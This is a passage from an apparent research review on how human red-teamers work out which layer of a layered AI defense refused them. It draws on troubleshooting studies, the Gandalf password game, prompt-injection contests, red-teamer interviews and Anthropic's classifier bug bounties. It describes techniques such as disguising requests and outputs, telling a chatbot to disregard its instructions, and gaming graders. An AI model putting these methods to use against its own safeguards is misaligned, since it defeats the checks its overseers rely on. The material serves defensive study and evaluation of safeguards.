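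The more skilled students in this study considered more hypotheses, the reverse of what Vessey found. The novice averaged three per problem, and the other two students averaged five or six. The results probably differ because a beginner who knows few causes of a symptom can't propose many, while Vessey's novices guessed wrong at first and had to keep guessing. The number of hypotheses a person proposes is therefore a poor measure of how well they diagnose.

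The fourth car wouldn't start because of a fault in the ground wiring of its computer. The advanced student connected a wire to bypass part of the fuel pump's circuit, confirmed that the pump ran, checked the connection from the computer to the fuel injector, and found fuel in the line. The student concluded that the injector's solenoid, an electrically operated valve, was bad "because everything else checks out". Lancaster and Kolodner quote this sequence at length as an example of well-organized knowledge, but the diagnosis was wrong. Neither of the other students found the fault either.

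Elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete and every check is sound. A red-teamer who rules out the input classifier and the model, and therefore blames the output classifier, is assuming both, but the stack may contain a layer they don't know about.

Weak reasoning can also produce the right answer. On a car that cranked slowly, the novice found that the battery was about two volts low, remembered that each cell supplies two volts, and correctly diagnosed a dead cell. The advanced student made the same diagnosis only after testing the starter and the alternator, either of which could have explained a weak battery. A study that recorded only the final diagnosis would have scored them equally.

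Van Gog and colleagues used eye tracking to look for smaller differences in skill. They compared the five most efficient and the five least efficient of 26 students as each repaired a simulated electrical circuit. The battery was much too weak for the circuit's three lamps, a switch short-circuited one of the lamps, and the meters were the wrong way round. This is one of the few repair tasks that resemble a layered defense, because fixing one fault isn't enough. Even with a stronger battery, the short-circuited lamp would light only when the switch was open.

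The better students spent a larger share of their time studying the circuit before they first pressed the switch, while the weaker students tended to press it almost immediately to see what would happen. Before that first press, the better students directed about 11% of their glances at the battery, compared with about 5% for the weaker students. The better students also spent a larger share of their time between the first repair and the next one, apparently because they examined the result in more detail.

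This is weak evidence. The researchers made about a dozen comparisons between the groups and accepted results at a significance level of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. Five comparisons met that level, but none would have met 0.05. The researchers had also chosen the two groups partly by performance on this same task, and they say the samples don't warrant definite claims. Still, the pattern fits Vessey's observation that her novices were anxious to reach a solution and her experts were content to read.

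*A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hall, Gott and Pokorny, 1995) describes an interview method from a much larger US Air Force project, based on studies of more than 200 aircraft maintenance technicians. One expert chooses a fault and another, who doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. The first expert reports the result of each step, and an interviewer asks the second to explain the reason for each action and interpret each result. The second expert must not know the fault in advance, because experts who don't know it consider a much wider range of hypotheses than those who do. The same bias probably affects red-teamers who explain a successful attack afterwards, since they know which of their theories was right and can easily leave out the others.

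### When experience gets in the way

If experts rely on remembered faults, an unusual fault could mislead them. *Expert error in trouble-shooting* (Besnard and Bastien-Toniazzo, 1999) tested this idea with a faulty electronic circuit. It predicted that under some conditions novices would find the fault with fewer tests than experts and avoid fixating on a wrong explanation. The data suggested that the novices performed better than the experts.

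*Expert error. The case of trouble-shooting in electronics* (Besnard, 2000) reports that expert technicians took irrelevant actions when the symptoms were atypical. The proposed explanation is that experts learn which faults go with which symptoms, and apply these pairings even when they don't fit. *Troubleshooting in Mechanics* (Besnard and Cacitti, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion about expert mechanics, who matched symptoms to procedures automatically. It describes this strategy as usually powerful, but so rigid that an expert may not find an atypical fault at all.

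These experiments used faults of a kind that should mislead experts, so they don't show that experience is a handicap in general. Matching a fault to remembered ones can be the best policy even if it sometimes fails badly. Suppose an expert who relies on memory finds a typical fault in 5 minutes but takes an hour to find an atypical one, while careful reasoning takes 20 minutes for either. If one fault in 20 is atypical, relying on memory takes about 8 minutes on average. Careful reasoning becomes faster only when more than about 27% of faults are atypical. These numbers are invented, but the share of atypical faults clearly matters a great deal, and it is likely to be much higher for a system that somebody keeps changing.

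One can see such a habit beginning in the mechanics study. In the third week the fault was in the connection behind a fuel pump fuse. The next week's car had the same complaint, and the intermediate student checked that fuse first, explaining that this was because of the previous car. It was a reasonable thing to do, and it took little time. It becomes fixation only if the mechanic can't let go of the idea when the fuse turns out to be fine. (The student did go on to other hypotheses, six in all, but never reached a diagnosis.)

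Rasmussen had found a more dangerous version among reactor operators. He reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear facilities and concluded that in nearly all of them, the operators could have responded appropriately if they had known the plant's state. Reactor operators typically distrusted readings that indicated a rare but risky condition. He compared them to the French astronomer Lalande, who in 1795 noticed that a star had moved between two observations. Because Lalande knew that stars don't move like that, he crossed out the first observation and put a question mark next to the second. The object was Neptune, which astronomers didn't discover for another half century.

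Lalande's decision was reasonable, because mistakes are far more common than new planets. But he should have looked again, since one more observation might have settled the question. Red-teamers will often be in his position, because most odd results from a chatbot are due to chance and an occasional one is the first sign of a weakness in a layer.

### What training changes

Teaching novices the strategies experts use may not help if the novices lack basic troubleshooting skills. *Training of systematic diagnosis* describes two studies that aimed to improve the training of naval maintenance technicians. In the first, novices had trouble recalling what they knew when they needed it, such as when thinking of possible causes. They also lost track of where they were in the diagnosis and what to do next. The researchers then built a computer system to guide trainees through the process. The second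 study found that the system's support for strategy was not effective, possibly because the trainees lacked those basic skills.

*A method for cognitive task analysis* (Schaafstal and Schraagen, 1992) makes this result easier to interpret. It separates the overall strategy for a task, the local procedures for carrying out each part, and the subject knowledge that both depend on. For example, trainees whose strategy is to list the possible causes and then test them won't get far if they can't think of any causes or don't know how to test for them.

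One unsuccessful attempt doesn't show that strategy can't be taught. Van Gog and colleagues cite a structured approach to troubleshooting, which Schaafstal and two others described in 2000, as an example of the effective strategies that experts apply to unfamiliar systems. The naval result matters here because the observational studies compare people who differ in both knowledge and strategy. Helping people with strategy, without giving them years of experience, comes much closer to isolating what diagnosis contributes.

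Knowledge of the particular system did visibly help the student mechanics. After every session the instructor demonstrated the best way to find the fault. In the third week the intermediate student searched for the fuel pump relay, an electrical switch, in the manuals and all over the engine. A week later the same student went straight to it. Lancaster and Kolodner also cite earlier work indicating that good medical diagnosis depends more on knowledge of the problem area than on general diagnostic skill, though their own students differed in both.

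Hall and colleagues wanted technicians to learn why each procedure works as well as how to perform it. Someone who has only memorized the steps can be very fast in a stable workplace. When the workplace changes, technicians also need the reasons so they can reconstruct a forgotten step or invent a procedure for a situation their training didn't cover.

This suggests that a short course in diagnosis might not much help red-teamers who know few techniques and have never seen how layered safeguards fit together. It could do more for experienced red-teamers who know many techniques but tend to try them in the same order every time.

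### From a broken part to a working defense

Working out which layer refused a request is fairly similar to finding a fault, except that an outside tester usually can't inspect the individual layers. The mechanics could listen for the pump, check the line for fuel and bypass a component with a piece of wire. The nearest equivalent for red-teamers is the feedback on blocking decisions that OpenAI gave its four outside firms.

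The similarity weakens once the tester has identified the layer. Lancaster and Kolodner's students generally didn't have to repair the car after finding the fault, because diagnosis was the hard part. The researchers quote an old joke in which the mechanic charges ten cents for a screw and twenty dollars for knowing which one to replace. For a red-teamer, getting past a layer may well be harder than identifying it. In the three-layer example from the theory section, the output classifier took another 100 attempts even for an attacker who always knew which layer had refused.

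Red-teaming also differs from troubleshooting in that nothing in the stack is broken. Rasmussen's technicians found faults by looking for departures from normal operation, but refusing a harmful request is normal operation. The red-teamer is looking for a rare request that a working layer gets wrong. Vessey distinguishes debugging, which locates and corrects a known error, from testing, which reveals that errors exist. Red-teaming as a whole is closer to testing, and only the interpretation of refusals resembles debugging. The troubleshooting studies are therefore much more informative about how people identify which layer blocked a request than about how they get past that layer.

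These studies also provide little evidence about composition, or combining solutions to different layers. Vessey's programs and the mechanics' cars each had a single fault, so finding it finished the job. Van Gog and colleagues' circuit needed more than one repair, but turning a meter round doesn't undo the repair to the switch. A solution to one layer of an AI defense can undo the solution to another, and a skilled repairer may have had no practice with that problem.

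Quick checks are less useful when results are random. One look at a blown fuse is enough because it stays blown. But if a new wording gets past a layer 30% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who tries it three times still has about a 34% chance of seeing only failures. Vessey's novices held on to bad ideas for too long. A red-teamer testing a chatbot can also easily drop a good idea too soon, and copying the relaxed attitude of Vessey's experts to their guesses might lead to that mistake.

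Changes to the stack should hurt red-teamers who rely on memory. A veteran may have learned that a certain style of refusal comes from the input classifier, which could stop being true after an update. The experiments on expert error suggest that the veteran might then do worse for a while than a newcomer who has to work everything out. This prediction is based on studies of people troubleshooting circuits and engines, and it could easily fail for red-teamers who are used to frequent updates.

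Brute force may also work better against AI models than in repair. Vessey's shotgun programmer ended up with a program full of leftover changes, whereas a failed request to a chatbot leaves nothing to hinder the next attempt, unless the provider is monitoring the account. Success is also easier to recognize. Another of Vessey's novices found the bug in under 14 minutes, then spent 25 more making sure, because they didn't understand how the program worked. An attacker who gets a harmful answer can stop without learning why the request got through, though a hired red-teamer can't always do so, since the developer will want to know which layers to fix.

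## Records and interviews of human red-teamers

Unlike a car with one fault, games and contests can show how people get past several safeguards at once, because their organizers choose the layers and record who beats them. Interviews with red-teamers add what people think they are doing when they choose their next attempt, which the records leave out.

### A password game with removable layers

In late 2024, Pfister and colleagues turned their password game, Gandalf, into a randomized trial. In just over five weeks, 15,448 people sent 279,675 prompts to a chatbot that had been given a secret password. Each player got one of three OpenAI models and one of three versions of the task at random. In the general version, the chatbot answered any question. In the topic version, it would discuss only wizards, and in the summarization version, it summarized whatever text the player sent.

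The first level had no defense, and the second had only a brief defensive prompt. Players who passed both then faced three defenses one at a time, in random order: a word filter, a second model that checked each exchange, and a long, detailed instruction to the chatbot. The last level combined all three.

| Share of players who beat | General version | Summarization version | Topic version |
|---|---|---|---|
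| the undefended level | 89.3% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| the brief prompt | 62.4% | 25.6% | 38.4% |
| all three single defenses | 24.4% | 6.3% | 15.7% |
| the combined level | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Everyone who reached the combined level had already beaten each of its defenses separately. Pfister and colleagues report that only 2.9% of these players beat the combined level in the general version, 6.3% in the summarization version and 6.4% in the topic version. Taken at face value, these rates mean that combining solutions is very hard even for people who already have one for every layer.

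These percentages probably exaggerate the difficulty. They equal the last row of the table divided by the row above it, so they seem to count players who qualified for the combined level but never tried it. The paper also reports that 58% to 100% of sessions at that level failed, depending on the model and version. In the general version, 19% of sessions with GPT-3.5 succeeded, 22% with GPT-4 and none with GPT-4o mini. The two sets of figures are compatible only if most qualifying players left without sending a prompt, which was easy because every player could switch back to the ordinary game. If a fifth of those who tried the general version succeeded, only about one qualifier in seven tried it.

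Players at the combined level also had unusual help with localization. They saw an on-screen hint about the defense in each level, and at the last level they read that it combined all the earlier techniques. The word filter and the second model replaced the chatbot's answer with a preset refusal. In the general version, the long instruction gave the chatbot its own set sentence for refusing. Players who had just played the single levels knew what these refusals looked like and could use them as rough refusal labels, at least for telling the filters from the chatbot.

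Not knowing which layer had refused is therefore unlikely to be the main reason players failed. Many gave up, and composition probably stopped a good share of the rest, because an obvious way past one layer is what the other two are set up to block. In the general version, the word filter blocks any answer that contains the password, which encourages players to ask for it in disguise. But the second model checks for a list of disguises, and the long instruction forbids the chatbot from using them.

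(A bug also affected the general version. For about the first three weeks, the long instruction contained a wrong password alongside the right one. Pfister and colleagues didn't measure the effect but doubt that it was significant.)

### How many prompts the winners needed

The number of prompts that successful players sent looks like a good test of whether they solved the layers one at a time. In the general version with GPT-3.5, winners averaged 21 prompts against the word filter, 4 against the second model, 28 against the long instruction and 42 against the combination. The combined average is fairly close to the sum of the other three (54) and far below their product (about 2,600). With GPT-4, winners averaged 87 prompts at the combined level, compared with a sum of 64 and a product of about 7,700.

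But these averages leave out everyone who gave up, so they can't distinguish the two kinds of search. Suppose players at the combined level made blind attempts, each with a 1 in 2,600 chance of working, and quit after 84. About 3% would succeed, and they would also average about 42 prompts, because a success is as likely to come early as late.

The success rate is more informative. Blind search would succeed about 3% of the time, which matches the 2.9% success rate among qualifiers in the general version but is far below the 19% success rate in GPT-3.5 sessions where somebody tried. If the higher figure is the right one, players brought something useful from the earlier levels, which could have been partial solutions, practice, or the talent that got them that far.

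This rough calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and it takes the odds for each layer from people who beat it, which makes blind search look easier than it was. There were also few winners. Judging by the percentages in the table, about 60 to 150 people beat the combined level across all three versions.

### Sending the same attacks to every defense

Pfister and colleagues also tested whether their defenses block the same attacks. They took the last prompt from each session at the single-defense levels of the general and topic versions and sent it to all three defenses. They discarded duplicates and any attacks that the brief prompt alone could block. Of the remaining attacks, 14.5% were blocked by all three defenses and about 87% by at least one.

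The defenses therefore disagreed about nearly three quarters of the attacks. If the combined level had refused one of the attacks, there was about a five in six chance that the attack could beat at least one defense used alone. A player who noticed this would have had a reason to keep the attack.

However, the sample makes the defenses look more different than they are. Many of the last prompts had succeeded, and a prompt that has just beaten the word filter is unlikely to be one that all three defenses block. Discarding the attacks that the brief prompt stopped has a similar effect, because it removes the easiest ones to catch. The 14.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often the layers would agree on a new attack. The other 13% of attacks, which no defense blocked, did not necessarily reveal the password, because the researchers looked for typical refusal phrases in the replies, and a chatbot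 can withhold the password without using any of them.

They then simulated a limit on refusals. They selected sessions in which the player had found the password with a final prompt that none of the three defenses blocked, and ran all the earlier prompts from those sessions through the defenses. Closing a session at the third block by the combined defense stopped 75% of these attacks, so most of these players had sent at least three prompts that the combination would have refused before they found one that worked. Both diagnosis and brute force would produce such a string of failures.

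A real limit would probably stop fewer attackers than the simulated one. The players didn't know about the limit, so they had no reason to be careful. A player who knew about it could send more harmless probes or start a new session. The players also faced one defense at a time, while the simulation counted blocks by any of the three.

The defense blocks some honest users more often than others, depending on what they ask. With GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, the combined defense wrongly blocked about 2% of ordinary prompts. It also blocked 26% (GPT-4) and 32% (GPT-4o mini) of harmless prompts that Pfister and colleagues had written to resemble attacks, such as questions about ciphers. If blocks are independent, someone who sends ten ordinary prompts has less than a one in a thousand chance of being blocked at least three times. For ten prompts that resemble attacks, with an error rate of 30%, the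 chance is about 62%.

The best technique also depended on the chatbot's task. After adjusting for the model and the defense, Pfister and colleagues estimate that telling the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions worked about half the time in the summarization version but a fifth of the time in the general one. A summarizer should treat the player's text as material to summarize, so the player first has to get it to treat the text as a command. The general chatbot already follows players' requests, so the same technique helps less.

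Players who understood this difference could have picked the right technique sooner, but players working through a list would also have reached it eventually, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

### A contest with a hard last task

Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analyze a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 registered teams, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Of these teams, 213 solved the introductory challenge, 133 solved the second hardest, and 74 solved the final one, which required players to get around an AI system's access rules in several steps and extract private performance reviews.

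Of the 124 teams that solved ten or more challenges, 73 solved the final, while only one of the 93 teams that solved fewer did. This comparison is partly circular because the final counts toward a team's total.

The published figures are detailed enough to remove the circularity, and the gap remains almost as large. In the top group, 51 teams failed the final, so they must have solved all ten of the other challenges. Another 72 teams solved all 11. Of the 123 teams that solved the other ten, 72 (59%) also solved the final, compared with two of the remaining 94 teams (2%).

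Success on the other challenges therefore predicted success on the final very well, but it could reflect skill at diagnosis, a larger repertoire, or simply more time. If every team had a 9% chance of solving the final in each hour it spent on it, teams that spent ten hours would succeed about 61% of the time, and teams that gave up after 15 minutes would succeed about 2% of the time. This would reproduce the gap without any difference in skill. Such an extreme difference in time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but some difference is very likely, since all 123 teams with a perfect record tried the final and 47 of the others never opened it.

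Bozdemir and colleagues don't report how long teams spent on the final. Their log entries contain a time, a team and a challenge, but not the messages the team sent. The logs show 2,116 challenge launches and 1,772 solutions, or about 1.2 launches per solution. A team could presumably send hundreds of messages within one launch, so the low ratio doesn't show that teams rarely failed.

They conclude that layered, adaptive protections frustrate even skilled players. The drop from 133 solutions to 74 is consistent with this, but the final challenge differed from the others in its scenario and number of steps as well as its defenses. Some teams also solved it without using a feature the designers had built into the intended solution, so teams may have faced different obstacles.

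### What coded attacks reveal

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, runs contests that produce much more detailed records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one with 464 participants. They attacked AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Participants tried to make the agents do something harmful by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

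The organizers asked vendors to switch off any classifiers around their models, so this contest can't show how people deal with a full stack of defenses. But it is one of the few in which researchers have categorized what the players did. They used language models to tag the attacks and group the tags, then checked the result by hand and ended up with 27 strategies. The most successful strategy worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, compared with an average of 3.2% for all attempts.

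A player's strategy, at least as the researchers coded it, was only weakly related to success. This is weak evidence against the idea that winning depends mostly on knowing the right technique. The figures are hard to interpret, though, because the average attempt used about four strategies and some players may have sent the same kind of attack repeatedly.

The records and interviews don't favor diagnosis either. *SoK* (2026), a review of these attacks, points out that nearly all 27 strategies concern how players constructed the hidden instructions. A category for diagnosis would have to connect one attempt to the next, for example by marking whether the player changed the part that had caused the refusal.

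Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the success rate stayed roughly flat. Steady learning about how each model refused might be expected to raise the rate. But the rate could stay flat even if players were learning, because newcomers kept joining or because players moved on to harder scenarios after solving the easy ones. For a few models, the rate jumped after several thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found a powerful attack and started to reuse it.

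There was a lot of reuse. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all written by one participant. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A count of successes weights all 63 equally, although the first may have taken careful diagnosis, a long blind search or one good guess, and the other 62 probably took only small edits.

The contest also offers a loose comparison for how often solutions to separate layers can be combined into one attack. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Among attacks that produced the action, about 53% also met the other requirements against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 24% did against Claude Opus 4.5. These requirements were goals for the attacker, not defenses, and players aimed for both from the start. But if solutions to separate layers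 combined that often, attacking layer by layer would keep nearly all of its theoretical advantage over brute force.

Later rounds may be more useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, lists further rounds of this contest through August 2026. In October, Gray Swan launched a larger one with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said all models in its public contests now have guardrails. If these guardrails include separate classifiers, the new records could show how people work on several layers at once.

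Fredrikson also told Kahn that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. This suggests that technical knowledge was not essential, at least when the targets were chatbots. Attacks on agents require more of it, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to make them.

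Comparing contests is risky because organizers give their players different instructions. Feffer and colleagues tested how much this matters by having an AI attacker make 22,500 attacks on five models, using 45 versions of red-teaming instructions. Success rates were higher with instructions that included examples of harm and lower with instructions that defined the harm explicitly. People may react differently from a program, but Gandalf's hints about each defense could easily have changed what its players tried.

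### What red-teamers say they do

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, many of them in their own time. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The participants included software engineers, researchers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewers asked them to demonstrate an attack and think aloud if they were willing.

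Much of what the participants described sounds like technique-cycling. One said, "you're just throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks". Another described a trance-like state of trial and error that could last an hour or two. Some asked the model to regenerate its answer, or started a new conversation to clear whatever had sent the last one off course. One made a grid of attack methods and sensitive personal attributes and worked through the combinations. This is much more systematic, but the participant still chose each attempt from the grid rather than in response to the last refusal.

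Other participants clearly did diagnose. One looked for individual problems in the model's output and worked backwards to a fix for each. A few built their own version of the target with instructions they had written, so they could tell whether an attack had really worked and how much weight the model gave each instruction.

Inie and colleagues describe the participants' approach using the philosopher Donald Schön's idea of "reflection-in-action", in which someone facing an unfamiliar case explores it, tries a move and tests a hypothesis at the same time. If this is right, red-teamers may not experience diagnosis and technique-cycling as separate activities. A message can be both the next trick on a list and a test of a hunch about the last refusal, and the sender may be unable to say which mattered more.

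Most participants had no organized way of recording their prompts or the model's answers, and many thought they should have one. The lack of records would limit diagnosis in particular, because testers can't check a hunch against earlier messages they haven't kept.

The participants also had little need to diagnose the occasional failed attempt, because they nearly always succeeded within an afternoon. One struggled to remember a single failure when interviewers asked whether any model could be made to misbehave. The participants' targets were much simpler than the layered defenses of 2026, so their habits may be a poor guide to how people attack such defenses now.

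More recent interview studies include professionals but focus mostly on other topics. *Organization Matters* (2025) includes questions about testing strategies, though its main subject is how organizations affect the work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) covers how 22 practitioners develop their techniques and datasets. Its interviewers read participants' published papers and datasets beforehand to discourage participants from remembering their work as tidier than it was. This is a good safeguard against misremembering a method, but it can't show why someone chose one message over another.

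*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team works. The team starts from the harm that an attacker could cause and works backwards to ways of causing it. It also skips techniques that the target can't process, such as hiding an instruction in an encoding that a small model doesn't understand.

Choosing techniques this way takes knowledge of the system but no information from earlier refusals, so it isn't diagnosis. An observer could easily confuse the two because in both cases the tester skips attempts that would have failed.

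In one of the team's cases, the testers tried a variety of techniques on a model that accepted both text and images, and found its refusals much easier to get past with an image. They learned this by comparing successes and failures across many attempts, not by working out the cause of any one refusal. A program that tried every technique on both kinds of input could have found the same weakness.

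In another operation, the testers first discovered which internal functions an application had, then used that knowledge to reach private data. The first step was useful only for the information it provided. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the most effective strategies often combine tactics against several weaknesses, and that testers who ignore parts of the system such as input filters will probably miss important vulnerabilities. They therefore recommend attacking the whole system.

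But they also admit to having "little insight into why" a successful prompt elicits harmful content. This suggests that even experienced professionals have only a shallow understanding of their successes. Diagnosis is still possible, since someone can identify the layer that refused without understanding how a language model works inside. The team also relies on PyRIT, its own software for running many techniques automatically, and says the software helps it find serious vulnerabilities faster. The paper gives no success rates for different ways of choosing the next attempt, so it can't show how much the team's judgment adds to the software.

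### Separating diagnosis from everything else

None of these sources compares people who diagnose with similar people who don't. The successful players may have been more persistent, had more practice or known more techniques. Inie and colleagues mention a study by Yu and colleagues of 92 people, in which those who rated their own jailbreaking knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. That could mean knowledge helps, success makes people confident, or these people also reason better about refusals.

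Researchers could learn more from the existing Gandalf data, which is public and includes the players' prompts. They could check what players at the combined level did after each kind of refusal. Someone who is diagnosing should tend to reword a message after the word filter blocks it, and change the request itself after the chatbot declines. Someone working through a list should make the same sorts of changes whichever layer refused. The researchers could then see whether players who adapted to the layer that refused did better than others who had sent as many prompts and found the earlier levels equally hard.

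Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because people who read refusals carefully probably differ in other ways too. Few players tried the combined level, so the result could also be too noisy to interpret. A better test would randomly assign players either to learn which layer refused them or to see the same refusal every time.

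## Long-running tests of deployed AI safeguards

Gandalf's players could leave the combined level whenever they got bored, and most seem to have done so. AI developers and governments run tests in which people spend weeks attacking real safeguards, often for money. They run these tests mainly to find out whether a defense holds, so the published results include much more detail about how long people tried than about how they chose their attempts.

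### Ten questions and no universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early large test. Anthropic had put input and output classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both trained on examples generated from what it calls a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the response partway.

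The company received 800 applications and invited 405 people through HackerOne, choosing them for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. The invitees included professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

Participants had to find one method that would make the system answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a rubric of key facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as a typical unrestricted answer. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. It paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method answered, and $95,000 in total. For most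 of the program, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate comes from usage logs, adjusted to match what participants said about their own hours, so it may be too high. Even 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 1,600 hours or so, assuming they turn up at random at a steady rate.

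One report did look universal at first, but it turned out that a bug had let the system send up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier flagged an answer. A tester reasoning from a diagram of the stack could easily have missed this bug, much as the advanced student mechanic missed a fault that wasn't on the list of suspected causes.

The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, which the bounty hunters never attacked. This version cut the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

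### Where the attempts failed

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts against the model with different layers switched on. This is one of the few published measurements of what each layer contributes against human attackers.

| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| The model's refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
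| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The model's refusals stopped only about one in eight of the prompts that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of what remained. Participants had apparently learned to get past the model's refusals, and the classifiers were the main obstacle. Because of masking, the figures don't measure the output classifier's strength on its own.

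The first row is the most surprising, because five in six prompts failed to get a sufficiently detailed answer from a model with no safeguards. Some were presumably probes or opening messages that were never meant to succeed. But Sharma and colleagues think the rate is low because participants changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the classifiers. This is a particularly simple case of composition failing, since a wording that no longer asks for the forbidden information will get past every layer and still be useless.

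Many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting the grading. Some participants asked a more innocent version of the question, and others elicited very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants had found the weakest part of the system, which was the scoring. This may have required them to diagnose how the contest worked, but not how the defense worked, and the feedback on which answers had passed probably helped.

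The choice of questions also mattered a great deal. Only four reports got an adequate answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. A method counts as universal only if it gets answers to every question, so adding or removing one hard question could change the headline result.

### A week in public

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone spend a week trying to get a classifier-protected Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's announcement and later update, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages over roughly 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another method borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of one answer.

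(The 339 may leave out the least successful people. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 users passed the first question, so anyone who failed it doesn't seem to be in the count.)

The public test's one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible with the earlier bounty's none in 4,720. If people had found universal jailbreaks at the public test's rate during the bounty, there would still have been about a 28% chance of finding none. The public test also had fewer questions and an automatic grader that gave quick feedback, which could explain some of the difference.

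The timing of the successes is more informative, because nobody finished in the first five days and four people finished in the last two. If each success had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of all four falling in the last two would be less than 1%. Participants evidently became more likely to succeed as the week went on. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so participants may have been learning how they behaved. They may also have been sharing tricks, working through the levels one at a time, or trying harder after Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. Only the first of these explanations would clearly be diagnosis, but all of them fit poorly with a blind search in which success is equally likely at any hour.

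### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic kept redesigning the classifiers and paying people to attack them. In the older design, the output classifier read answers without the questions, so attackers could exploit it with disguised answers that looked harmless. The new exchange classifier reads both together.

Disguises also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack of this general kind and to 49% with another. An attacker can thus get past every layer and be left with a much weaker model. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers who keep looking may find a disguise that weakens the model less.

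Participants had eight target questions, and a language model graded the answers with rubrics, as before. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets at least half the unrestricted score on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
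|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version saves compute by first checking all traffic with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations and takes very little compute to run. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than a second ordinary classifier's did. This is similar to what Yang found with fixed rules and a judge, and it probably explains why the combination was stronger than either classifier alone.

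Cost improved greatly, and robustness probably improved too, though that is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had eight in about a million queries, and luck alone would produce a gap that large between them and the older design only about 4% of the time.

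The campaigns also differed in ways this calculation doesn't account for. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, replaced four of the questions, and gave participants the old ones with their rubrics for practice. It also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Someone with a method that worked on six questions therefore had less reason to report it, though it would still have counted as high-risk.

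Four attacks on the older design were universal at the half-detail standard, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack on the exchange classifier was universal and took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues say that no attack from the bounty program on the two-stage version answered every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. That standard is stricter, so an attack may still have answered every question at half the detail. According to a footnote, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters found none for the final version, even at half the detail, in an estimated 1,736 hours.

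They sent those 198,000 queries at an average of about 114 an hour, or nearly two a minute. At that speed nobody can think carefully about every refusal. Some queries will have reused one wording across all eight questions, and programs probably sent many others. Much of the effort was therefore likely closer to brute force than to diagnosis. We can't tell from the average whether the person who found the one high-risk vulnerability worked the same way.

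### From ten minutes to seven hours

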